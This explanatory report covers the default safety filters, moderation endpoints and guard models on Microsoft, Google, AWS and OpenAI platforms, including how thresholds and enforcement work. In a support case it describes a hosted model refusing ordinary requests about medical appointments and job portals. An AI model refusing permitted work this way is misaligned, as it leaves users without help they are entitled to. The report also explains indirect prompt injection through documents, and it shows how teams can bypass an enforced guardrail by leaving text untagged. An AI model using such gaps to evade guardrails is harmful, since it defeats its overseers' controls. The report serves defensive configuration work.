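# Safety tools as default settings on cloud and AI model platforms

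## What a safety default is and which tools platforms bundle

A safety default is the protective setting that applies to an AI product when the customer building it doesn't choose one. Most companies that offer a chatbot or a writing assistant rent the underlying language model from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, or directly from a lab such as OpenAI. Their software sends text to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The seller also supplies safety tools, such as filters that block abusive text, services that score it, reports on bias and ready-made tests. Some of these tools run from the first request, while others have to be turned on.

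These tools go to practitioners, which here means anyone who builds, tests or manages an AI product, usually on a model someone else made. Many of them are not safety specialists, and a default setting may be their only contact with AI safety.

### Defaults, opt-in tools and enforced safeguards

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, filters prompts and replies by default. When a developer sets up a model there, Microsoft attaches a preset bundle of filters, which stays in place until someone assigns a different one. Microsoft and Amazon both call such a bundle a guardrail.

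An opt-in tool is one the platform offers but does not run until the customer turns it on or calls it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Moderation* describes a free tool of this kind. It takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, such as harassment or self-harm. The tool does not block content itself, so if the developer's code ignores the scores, the content goes through.

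An enforced safeguard is a protection that the developer cannot switch off. The platform may impose it. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the API for the company's Gemini models always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, regardless of the developer's settings. The developer's employer may also impose one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains how a central security team can apply one guardrail to every model call in every account its organisation owns. The teams in those accounts cannot edit it.

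The distinction between a default and an enforced safeguard is not always clear in real products. Microsoft lets customers change the level at which its preset filters block content, but only customers it has approved may turn the filters off. The level is therefore a default, while the filter itself is close to an enforced safeguard. A safety tool can also be off by default. Google has both always-on and adjustable filters, and the adjustable ones are off by default for recent Gemini models because Google considers the models safe enough on their own for most uses.

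### The four families of tools

A content filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories. It checks prompts and replies as they pass between the user and the model, and automatically allows or blocks them. A moderation endpoint, such as OpenAI's, takes the same input but returns scores, and the caller decides what to do with them. Both tools use a harm taxonomy, a list of defined categories that they are meant to detect.

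Guard models do a similar job with a full language model. The developer gives the guard model a written policy and the conversation. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated, and the developer's code determines what happens next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built one at Meta, called Llama Guard, because existing tools, made for moderating online content, suited chatbots poorly. Each tool enforced a fixed policy, and none separated the risk in a user's question from the risk in the chatbot's answer.

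Bias reports come from fairness toolkits, which are software libraries or cloud services that measure differences in how a model treats groups. AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* describes the usual arrangement, in which the user supplies a dataset, such as past loan applications, and access to the model's predictions, and the service returns a file of metrics and a visual report. A data scientist reads the report or passes it to a compliance team or a regulator.

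An evaluation harness runs a chosen set of tests on a model, using fixed prompts and scoring rules, and reports the scores. Whoever is selecting or releasing the model decides what score is good enough. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) develop lm-eval, a popular open-source harness, and describe it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They take no position on which tests people should run, but they choose the default configuration that ships with each test. Cloud platforms have equivalents. Microsoft's ready-made tests range from the fluency of a reply to whether an agent, a model that can operate other software, picked the right tool for a task.

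Filters and guard models run while a user waits for a reply. Bias reports and harnesses produce numbers for someone to read later, and a bad number has no effect until that person acts on it.

### One request through a customer-service chatbot

Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is generally not the one that serves it to the public, and that the user is a third party. On a cloud platform, the model maker, the cloud provider, the employer and the developer can all affect the safety settings. Suppose a furniture shop runs its support chatbot on Microsoft Foundry with the default filters, and a customer writes, "Third broken chair. I could murder whoever packed this."

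Microsoft's classifiers first check the input, rating the message for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and looking for attempts to trick the model into dropping its rules. If a rating reaches the blocking level, Microsoft returns an error that names the category, and the chatbot has no answer to show. Microsoft wrote the category definitions, trained the classifiers and preset the level. The developer may have changed that level, and the employer may have limited how far, since Microsoft lets an organisation require minimum guardrails across a whole subscription. The developer also decides what the angry customer sees on the screen. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* advises developers never to let the app crash or show a blank page at this point, which suggests that some apps do.

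On AWS, the same check runs only if the developer requests a guardrail or their employer has enforced one. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the developer specifies the guardrail in the call to the model, and AWS charges for each kind of check the guardrail contains.

Then the model writes a reply. The model maker's training largely determines what it will refuse to say, and the developer tells it, in standing instructions, to talk about furniture. If the chatbot is an agent, it may also look up the order in the shop's database. Foundry can inspect what the agent sends to the database and what comes back, though both checks are still early releases. An agent's own guardrail completely overrides the one on its model, so a developer can accidentally remove this protection by leaving the two checks out of the agent's guardrail.

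The output check applies the same four categories to the reply and also searches it for copyrighted text. The parties who set the input check also set this one. If a reply fails, AWS either replaces it with a message the developer wrote in advance or sends it with personal details masked.

The last tool is the log. Foundry can record each step, test a sample of live conversations, and alert staff when replies turn harmful. The developer sets up most of this, but Microsoft says that quality and safety tests are on by default in the area where developers try out their agents, and that customers pay for them. AWS combines the check and the log in a "detect mode", in which the guardrail records what it finds but blocks nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for trials, so the developer can count the guardrail's mistakes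 before they affect customers.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Those mistakes come in two kinds, and the balance between them depends on the threshold, which is the score or severity level at which a tool flags or blocks content. The table shows ten invented messages to the furniture shop, each with a human reader's verdict and an imaginary classifier's score.

| Message | Human verdict | Score |
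|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | acceptable | 0.01 |
| Can I return a lamp without its box? | acceptable | 0.02 |
| This is useless, I want my money back. | acceptable | 0.10 |
| Your driver was rude to my mother. | acceptable | 0.20 |
| Which of your knives cuts through bone? | acceptable | 0.45 |
| I could murder whoever packed this. | acceptable | 0.65 |
| People like your driver should go back where they came from. | harmful | 0.40 |
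| Your driver is worthless scum. | harmful | 0.70 |
| I know where your driver lives. He'll regret this. | harmful | 0.85 |
| I will stab the next driver you send. | harmful | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags three harmful messages and the harmless figure of speech about murder. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable messages it wrongly flags, is therefore one in six, or 17%. It misses the xenophobic remark, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful messages it misses, is one in four, or 25%. A threshold of 0.3 catches all the harmful messages but also blocks the question about knives, which doubles the false positive rate to 33%. A threshold of 0.8 blocks no acceptable messages but lets half the harmful ones through. Sorting all ten messages correctly would require a better classifier, because the figure of speech scores higher than the xenophobic remark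 and no threshold can allow the first while blocking the second.

Real traffic is harder to filter because few messages are harmful. If ten messages in 10,000 are harmful, a false positive rate of just 1% produces about 100 wrong flags. Even if the classifier catches all ten harmful messages, roughly ten of every eleven flags are wrong. A single advertised figure is therefore not enough to judge a filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) reports that the filters block up to 88% of harmful text and images. That implies a false negative rate of at least 12% on whatever test AWS used, but it doesn't show the false positive rate.

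A "medium" threshold measures different things on Microsoft's platform and the Gemini API. Microsoft's levels measure severity, meaning how bad the content is, while the Gemini API blocks by probability, meaning how likely the content is to be harmful at all. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might rate as more probable than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the second worse. The direction of the scale is also confusing. In its guardrails overview, Microsoft calls the "Low" setting the least restrictive but describes it as flagging everything from low severity upwards, which would make it the strictest.

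### How the tools came to be bundled

The first of these tools was for comment sections. In February 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, an API that scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the tool was needed because moderators at The New York Times were reviewing some 11,000 comments a day and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Publishers decided what to do with the scores. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* reported that some critics already saw such efforts as censorship.

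Platforms then added fairness tools. On 19 September 2018, IBM (2018) announced a cloud service that detects bias while a model is making decisions, along with an open-source toolkit for researchers and data scientists. IBM had a commercial reason to package the two, since its own research found that 63% of enterprises lacked the in-house talent to manage AI, according to Biometric Update's *IBM launches real-time algorithmic bias detection tools*. Amazon went further in December 2020 by putting bias reports inside SageMaker, its service for building and running machine-learning models, as *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) describes.

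Chatbots then changed what needed checking. When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, Inan and colleagues named moderation services from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft as the obvious tools for a chatbot developer to reuse. Meta let anyone download and adapt Llama Guard. OpenAI's current line of moderation models, which also processes images, goes back to a version OpenAI dated September 2024. On 3 April 2026, AWS made its organisation-wide enforcement generally available.

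Agent platforms now sell safety tools as one package. Microsoft combines content filters, simulated attacks and agent controls under the name Foundry Safety, and some of those controls work on agents that run outside Microsoft's platform. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes agent applications that each come with default guardrails, which the developer can modify. Platforms can also stop offering a bundled tool to new customers. AWS did this with SageMaker Clarify on 30 July 2026, and its *Clarify availability change* explains how to compute the same bias metrics with open-source libraries.

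### Two questions about bundled tools

Bundled tools may protect people who would otherwise have no protection, because a small team with no safety staff gets a working filter without having to set it up. This holds only if the team keeps the preset, the filter catches a useful share of harm, and the model would not have refused anyway. A shortage of tools is probably not what limits protection. Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production, although that readiness assumes a company that wants to cooperate.

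Bundling safety tools could lock in immature methods, because people may keep using a method that others use, or because switching is hard, even where a better one exists. Biderman and colleagues warn that good practice in testing language models can become obsolete within a year or two, and a default configuration can easily last longer than that. Microsoft now advises developers to tailor guardrails to each agent's purpose instead of relying on one default for all, but if a developer does nothing, the agent still inherits its model's guardrail.

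Automatic updates, however, can bring a better method to every customer at once, as when AWS improves the models behind its filters without any action by the customer. They can also disrupt settings that worked before, and OpenAI cautions that policies tuned to its moderation scores may need recalibration after an upgrade. These updates replace the classifier, but the list of harms it looks for and the threshold for blocking can stay the same for years.

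## Platform documents: which content filters run unless someone changes them

Microsoft, Google and Amazon document which content filters run by default. A developer who changes nothing gets very different protection from each company.

Documentation is good evidence of how a vendor intends its product to work, but weaker evidence of what happens to any particular request. Vendors rewrite these pages often and sometimes leave outdated sentences beside the new ones, so each row of the table below has a date. The first row is based on Microsoft's list of default policies. The Gemini rows are based on Google's guide for developers and its *Safety and content filters*, which covers the same family of models on Google Cloud. The last row is based on AWS's announcement of organisation-wide enforcement for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers rent models.

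| Platform | As of | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, text models | June 2026 | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at the medium threshold, on prompts and replies; a check for attacks in user prompts; checks for copyrighted text and code in replies | Checks for instructions hidden in documents, for personal data and for unsupported claims (as of December 2025) |
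| Gemini API | October 2026 | Built-in protections against core harms | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | July 2026 | Blocks on child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data | The same five filters |
| Amazon Bedrock | April 2026 | No guardrail | All guardrail checks, until a customer creates a guardrail and applies it |

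A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Microsoft checks for jailbreaks unless the customer turns the check off, while Google checks only if the customer turns it on.

### What Microsoft's medium threshold blocks

Microsoft's classifiers rate text as safe, low, medium or high in each of the four harm categories. By default, the service blocks anything rated medium or high. The next table summarizes Microsoft's definitions for two of the categories.

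| Level | Hate | Violence | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | News, history or statistics that mention a group | Harmless uses of violent words, such as "You are the bomb!" | Allowed |
| Low | General insults, such as "I hate you! You are so stupid." | Violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify violence | Allowed |
| Medium | Descriptions of a group as inferior, such as a claim that nobody should hire old people | Threats, violent fantasies and advice on hurting someone | Blocked |
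| High | Calls for violence against a group | Terrorist propaganda and plans for attacks | Blocked |

The message from the furniture shop's customer who "could murder whoever packed this" should pass the filter, because it is a figure of speech, like Microsoft's own example of safe text. If the classifier classifies it as a threat, the message counts as medium severity and the service blocks it.

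Microsoft's definitions put some harmless text at a severity level that the default filter blocks. Microsoft lists historical references to the Holocaust under medium violence, even when the writer neither endorses nor glorifies it. If that definition is read literally, the default could stop a history tutor from answering an ordinary question. The default also allows the insult in the table, which might worry a company building a chatbot for children.

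That company could choose the strictest threshold, which also blocks low-severity content, but this would block some requests for help. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and is asking for advice.

Microsoft trained and tested the text filters for these categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many other languages, but the quality might vary. A Polish-language chatbot therefore gets the same default settings with less assurance that they work.

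### Where Microsoft's default does not reach

Microsoft's default filtering has exceptions, although Microsoft describes it as applying to all models. The guardrails cover models sold by Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but not prompts and replies handled by audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists more exceptions for serverless deployments, where the customer calls a model without managing the machines it runs on. In these deployments, filtering is unavailable for some specialised models, such as those that forecast a series of numbers. For language models, customers can turn filtering off with a switch on the deployment's page. Developers who call the model through an API other than Microsoft's standard one for these deployments get no filtering unless they add it themselves.

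The default threshold can also vary with how a customer obtains a model. Image models on serverless deployments start at the low threshold, which is stricter than the medium threshold Microsoft lists for image generation in its Azure OpenAI service.

Even on a covered model, a request completes without filtering if the filtering system is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The model's reply arrives with the usual success code, and the only sign of a problem is an error message in the part of the response that reports filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message.

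The filter also checks less of the conversation than a developer might expect. In the usual chat format, Microsoft checks the latest user message for the four harms. It doesn't list the developer's standing instructions or earlier turns among the text it checks.

Some of the checks that are off by default matter most for newer products. One looks for indirect attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read. An assistant that summarises emails is exposed to these attacks. To protect it, the developer must turn the check on and mark which parts of each prompt are documents, so that the filter can tell them apart from the user's own words.

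### Who may loosen Microsoft's filters

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* states that any customer can set the threshold for each harm category to low, medium or high, separately for prompts and replies. Any customer can also turn off the checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material, but some of these must stay on for the customer to be covered by the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims.

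Microsoft requires approval to turn off a harm filter or to switch it to "annotate only", a setting in which the filter reports what it finds but blocks nothing. As of December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. A small company without this status therefore could not turn the filter off.

Developers can't edit Microsoft's default guardrail, so to change the threshold they create a new one, adjust its controls and assign it to the model. They can adjust the four harm controls but not delete them without approval. They can also override the model's usual guardrail for a single call by naming a different one in that call. Developers may want to remove checks to reduce delay, since Microsoft estimates that guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they scan text.

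Microsoft advises developers to start with restrictive filtering, using "higher severity thresholds", and relax it later. This advice is easy to misread because a high threshold on Microsoft's scale blocks only the most severe content, so a developer who follows it literally starts with the loosest setting available.

A support case from December 2025 shows that a default's effects can be hard to identify. In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, Rehman (2025) reported that Microsoft's default filters were sometimes blocking or changing phone numbers that customers gave to a company's bots. Emails went out without conversation transcripts, and text messages contained wrong values. A Microsoft support moderator replied within an hour and blamed the medium-threshold defaults. The moderator suggested creating a custom filter and, if that failed, applying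 for modified filtering.

That diagnosis doesn't fit Microsoft's documentation. None of the four harm categories covers phone numbers. The filter for personal data is off by default and checks only the model's replies, whereas Rehman said that user prompts were triggering the problem. Rehman and the moderator also seemed unsure how the settings work. Rehman believed that a custom filter could not override the default, and the moderator partly agreed, but Microsoft tells customers in its guide to replace the default with a custom one. The thread never established the cause. The case is poor evidence that the medium threshold was responsible, though it is good evidence that legitimate input went missing and that the developer couldn't tell why.

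### How Google's default went from medium to off

Google has loosened the Gemini API's default filters since 2024. In July 2024, Google set all four harm categories to "Block some", which blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By November 2025, Google listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models (those past the preview stage) and kept "Block some" for the others. It had also added election-related queries as a fifth category with its own defaults. By October 2026, Google listed Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

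"Block none" and Off both let everything through the adjustable filters, but Google returns content ratings only under "Block none". An app can record those ratings or use them to apply its own rules. A developer who relies on the current default, Off, has no ratings to show what a filter would have caught.

Google explains the current default by saying that the models are safe enough on their own for most uses, but it gives no test results to support this. In 2024 it said almost the same about blocking at medium, which it called a baseline designed to work for most use cases.

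The explanation is plausible, because if the model already refuses most harmful requests, a filter adds little protection and still blocks some harmless messages. But a filter can also catch a harmful reply that the model should have refused to write. Google warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, "especially when they're explicitly prompted", and recommends several layers of protection in its guide for app developers. Whether the filter is redundant depends on how many harmful replies the model still writes despite its training and how many of those the filter would stop, and Google's documentation gives neither number.

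Developers may also be wrong about which default they have. In November 2025, the guide that listed "Block none" for newer models still contained an older sentence saying that the API blocked medium-probability content by default. In July 2026, the Google Cloud guide listed the default for recent models as Off in one place and medium in another. A developer who reads the outdated line may think a filter is running when it isn't. Developers can check by sending a prompt that the filter should block, a test Microsoft recommends for its own defaults.

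AWS improves its filters without any action by the customer. Google instead ties each adjustable filter to a version of the model and doesn't update the filter after that version's release. This protects an app from sudden changes in what the filter blocks. To get a better filter, the customer has to wait for a newer model, where the filter will be off unless the customer turns it on.

### Severity and probability on Google Cloud

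On Google Cloud, a customer who turns the filters on can filter replies by both probability, which the Gemini API uses, and severity, which Microsoft uses. For each harm category, the classifier gives a reply a probability score and a severity score, both between 0 and 1, and sorts each score into negligible, low, medium or high. By default, the cloud API blocks the reply if either score reaches the threshold, but the customer can switch to probability alone.

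In Google's sample output, one reply has a probability score of 0.11 for hate speech, which counts as negligible, and a severity score of 0.28, which counts as low. By the classifier's estimate, the reply is probably not hate speech but would be mildly harmful if it were. The strictest threshold would block the reply under the API's default method, because the severity score reaches the low level, but would allow it under the probability method.

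The Google Cloud console, the web page where customers can change settings without writing code, uses only the probability score. A team could therefore test a threshold in the console, set the same one in its code and find that the app blocks more than the console did.

### How AWS enforces guardrails across an organisation

AWS advertises a blocking rate of up to 88% for Bedrock, but that rate applies only to guardrails that a customer has configured. A customer who configures none relies on the model's own training.

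Since April 2026, an employer has been able to close this gap for all its teams at once. Large AWS customers usually arrange their many accounts as a tree, with the organisation at the root, units such as departments below it, and individual accounts at the ends. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* explains that an administrator can attach a policy at any point in the tree. The policy names a guardrail, and every account below that point inherits it. AWS combines the inherited policies into one effective policy for each account. The administrator needs a separate guardrail for each AWS region, the geographical area where a group of data centres runs the service.

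An account can also have its own enforced guardrail, and a developer can name another in the call to the model. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that all three apply together, and the strictest version applies wherever they overlap. Suppose the furniture shop's parent company enforces a hate filter at a moderate setting, the shop's account masks card numbers, and the chatbot's developer requests a strict hate filter and a ban on discussing politics. The chatbot gets the strict hate filter, the masking and the ban. If the developer had requested a weak hate filter instead, the parent company's moderate setting would still apply, because a developer can add to the company's protections but can't reduce them.

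A team could get around this by leaving text untagged. Bedrock lets the calling software tag the parts of a prompt that a guardrail should check, which saves the company from checking the same standard text repeatedly. In its January 2026 guide, a draft for its European cloud, AWS tells administrators who want to close this workaround to set the policy to ignore the tags. The sample policy printed with that advice has the opposite setting, so an administrator who copies it still lets teams bypass the guardrail. The version AWS released in April offers the same choice under the names "Comprehensive" and "Selective", and AWS calls Comprehensive the safer default for a company that doesn't want to rely on its teams to tag the right content.

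Enforcement also depends on permissions. Software on AWS runs under a role, an identity with a list of permitted actions. Before the guardrail can work in another account, the administrator must share it with that account, and every role there needs permission to use it. AWS tells administrators to confirm that their most restricted roles can call the guardrail. The guide doesn't state whether a role without permission gets an error or an unfiltered reply, so a company would have to test this before relying on the enforcement.

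AWS is clearer about some other mistakes. It warns that if the policy contains the wrong address for the guardrail, the safeguards won't apply and the accounts won't be able to use the models. Enforcing a guardrail on a type of model that doesn't support it also produces an error, although administrators can exclude particular models. A wrong address therefore stops the app, so somebody is likely to notice quickly. When Microsoft's filter is down, the app keeps working without it, which is more convenient for users but makes the failure easier to miss.

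### Organisation-wide settings at Google and Microsoft

Google's nearest equivalent gives an employer less control. *Configure floor settings* describes minimum settings, or floors, for Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and replies. An employer can set a floor for the whole organisation, a folder of projects or one project. When floors conflict, the one set closest to the project applies. In Google's example, a folder requires a filter for malicious web links and a project inside it requires jailbreak detection. The project's floor applies, so its teams have to include jailbreak detection.

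A project's administrator can also disable an inherited floor. A floor that the employer sets above the project level is therefore a default for anyone with the right permission, and an employer who wants to enforce it would have to withhold that permission from project teams. Google can also run a floor in "inspect only" mode, which detects violations without blocking them.

A company that sets minimum guardrail controls on Microsoft's platform can exempt particular deployments. Microsoft then scans the company's models and reports which ones comply, though the first results may take a while. Microsoft's quickstart guide describes these reports but doesn't mention automatically blocking models that fall short, so someone may have to read the results and fix the problem. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* announced a compliance view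 that lets a company confirm that controls are in place across all its agents.

### Safeguards that the customer cannot switch off

Google's built-in protections for Gemini models cover cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and child exploitation. Google also blocks replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account or national identity numbers. On this point Google is stricter than Microsoft, whose personal-data filter is off by default.

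The model maker may add its own safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Unlike a block, this still gives the user an answer, but not from the model the developer chose.

A model maker's safeguards can stay in place when another company hosts the model. Microsoft offers Claude models on Foundry, including an option that runs them on Azure. InfoQ (2026) reported that under this option Anthropic's automatic safeguards can still flag content for review by Anthropic's safety staff, so a customer's data may occasionally leave Azure. It also reported that the models had no European data zone. InfoQ quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how they handle data.

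The effect of the model's own training is harder to identify, because a refusal from the model can look like a filter's. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, described an Azure service that refused simple requests about booking medical appointments and using a job portal, even with the violence and self-harm filters set to block only high-severity content. Azure's filter normally returns an error when it blocks a prompt, so a polite written refusal suggests that the refusal came from the model. A Microsoft support moderator also suspected the model, saying that GPT-5.4 models seemed more restrictive and suggesting GPT-5.1 or 5.2. But another participant had stopped the refusals by moving the model to a different Azure region, which is hard to explain by training alone. Mujtaba could adjust only the filters and couldn't tell which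 layer was causing the refusals.

### How many customers keep the presets

None of these documents gives the share of customers who keep the default settings. Under Microsoft's approval rule, a customer without approval who uses an ordinary Azure text model has the four harm filters on at some threshold, so the only unknown is how many of these customers have changed it from medium. The unknown is larger for Gemini and Bedrock, because a customer who keeps the default there has no adjustable filter running.

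The effect of Google's change also depends on what share of developers had set their own threshold, and that number is again missing. Apps with a threshold set in their code would have kept it when the default changed, so the change made little difference if most developers had set one. Apps without one lost the filter when they moved to a newer model, possibly without anyone on the team deciding that they should.

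Google, Microsoft and AWS could each answer this from their own records. Support forums can't replace those records, because people post there when a filter gets in their way. Developers have little reason to post if their filter works or if they don't realize they have no filter.

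## Technical reports: how moderation endpoints and guard models classify text

Platform documents list the filters that run but give little detail about how a filter classifies text. The companies and researchers who build these classifiers explain that in technical reports. The reports are good evidence of how a tool works and what its makers count as harm, but weaker evidence of how well it works for anyone else, because makers often test a tool on examples they labelled under their own definitions.

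### How OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores a message

Some of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's free moderation endpoint are narrower versions of others. Self-harm, for example, has a general category and separate ones for stating an intent to self-harm and for giving instructions. The definition of hate covers only certain kinds of groups, such as religious ones, so OpenAI classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment.

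OpenAI returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. In its example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which OpenAI flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. OpenAI therefore applies thresholds, although its guide doesn't state them. A developer who uses only the flags accepts those thresholds, but a film archive, for example, could use the scores instead and set a higher threshold for violence.

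Accuracy varies a lot across the thirteen categories of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, so an app that relies on all of them equally gets uneven protection. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a number from 0 to 1 that summarises how well a classifier ranks harmful text above harmless text across all thresholds. In OpenAI's tests from September 2024, the endpoint scored 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

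Only six of the categories work on images. Hate is not one of them, so OpenAI returns a hate score of 0 for any image submitted without text, even a racist cartoon.

Since June 2026, developers have been able to request moderation scores in the same call that generates a reply, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. If the app displays words as the model produces them, the scores arrive too late to stop a harmful reply. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so an app that blocks everything flagged will block some refusals.

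### A "latest" version from 2024

OpenAI's sample code calls the classifier omni-moderation-latest, an alias that OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. Developers who don't want an upgrade to disrupt their thresholds can pin the version by requesting an exact dated one.

The alias seems to have been very stable so far. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists only one dated version, from 26 September 2024, and the changelog shows no general successor up to 24 November 2026. OpenAI added a classifier for child sexual abuse images that month, but only approved organisations can use it. An app that calls "latest" is therefore probably still using a classifier more than two years old. OpenAI built that classifier on GPT-4o (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024) and has since released the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families.

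Because of this stability, thresholds that developers tuned in 2024 should still work. Developers who chose the alias to get improvements have probably received none. A pinned version works only while OpenAI offers it, and the company ended access to its older text-only moderation models in October 2025.

### How a guard model reads a policy

Developers can't edit the endpoint's definitions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns to tell safe content from unsafe content using thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a written policy. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so the maker has to retrain it to change a definition.

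A guard model receives the policy as text every time it classifies a conversation. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard an instruction to classify either the user's or the chatbot's messages, followed by a numbered list of harms, the conversation and the required answer format. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, and outputs the listed number for criminal planning.

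The model has to learn to follow the policy in its prompt. Meta's team collected 13,997 prompt-response pairs, had in-house experts label them, and trained Llama 2, a general language model, on three quarters of them. In some training examples, the team deleted the category that the text violated from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that applied a general notion of harm instead of the policy would get these examples wrong.

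The training data was thin in places. Of the prompts, 3,915 fell under criminal planning but only 89 under suicide and self-harm.

Google's guard model, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), checks text for one category of harm at a time. The prompt contains a single rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the model answers "Yes" if the text breaks it and "No" if it doesn't. Developers get a separate score for each harm and can set different thresholds, but they have to run the model once per category.

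### How two possible answers become a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes one, it computes a raw score for every token that could come next. Llama Guard's first token should be either "safe" or "unsafe". If *u* is the raw score for "unsafe" and *s* is the raw score for "safe", the probability that the text is unsafe is:

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

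The exponential function, exp, makes both numbers positive, so dividing one of them by their sum gives a result between 0 and 1. Suppose the angry furniture shop customer's message, with the words "could murder whoever packed this", gets *u* = 1.2 and *s* = 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) is about 1.49, so the probability is 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. The shop would block the message at a threshold of 0.5 and allow it at 0.7.

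The probability depends only on the difference between the raw scores, which is 0.8 here. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5. Models are usually set to write the token with the higher score, so a developer who reads only the word "safe" or "unsafe" is using a threshold of 0.5, perhaps without realising it.

The formula in *ShieldGemma* has two more adjustable numbers, a temperature *T* and a constant *α*. Here *y* and *n* are the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

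p(Yes) = (exp(y/T) + α) / (exp(y/T) + exp(n/T) + 2α)

Google's team used *T* = 1 and *α* = 0 in its tests, which gives the same result as the simpler formula. Raising either number pulls every score towards 0.5. At *T* = 2, the customer's score would fall from 0.69 to about 0.60. No score can cross 0.5 this way, so changing *T* or *α* affects only developers who use a threshold other than 0.5.

Google's team combined the category scores into one verdict by taking the highest. A longer list of harms can therefore produce more false alarms. If each of six categories wrongly flagged a different 2% of acceptable messages, the tool would wrongly flag 12%. Real categories overlap, so the total would usually be lower.

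### What a swappable policy changes

Inan and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard adapts to a new policy, using 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. Without adaptation, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837. Putting OpenAI's categories in the prompt raised this to 0.847, and adding a few examples per category raised it to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's endpoint.

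The model did only slightly better with the new policy than with the old one, so most of its performance on this test came from its training. It was also not a hard test of whether the model can follow an unusual policy, because it combined all the categories into a single judgment of safe or unsafe, and Meta and OpenAI probably agree on most of those judgments.

Researchers disagree about whether Llama Guard supports custom policies. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists Llama Guard versions 1 to 4 as lacking support for user-defined categories. Anyone can write a new policy in the prompt, as Inan and colleagues did, so the disagreement may be about whether the model follows it reliably.

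In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it designed to work with any policy a developer writes. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, which standard harm lists don't cover. The model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model received several policies at once and got credit only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of the examples, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was based on.

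That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. With three policies and independent errors, a model that was right 77% of the time on each would get all three right about 46% of the time. With more policies, the same result would imply higher accuracy on each.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's reasoning can also contain invented material that doesn't match the developer's policy. Reasoning models are also expensive to run, so for subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and then has a reasoning model review it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power, which few small teams could afford.

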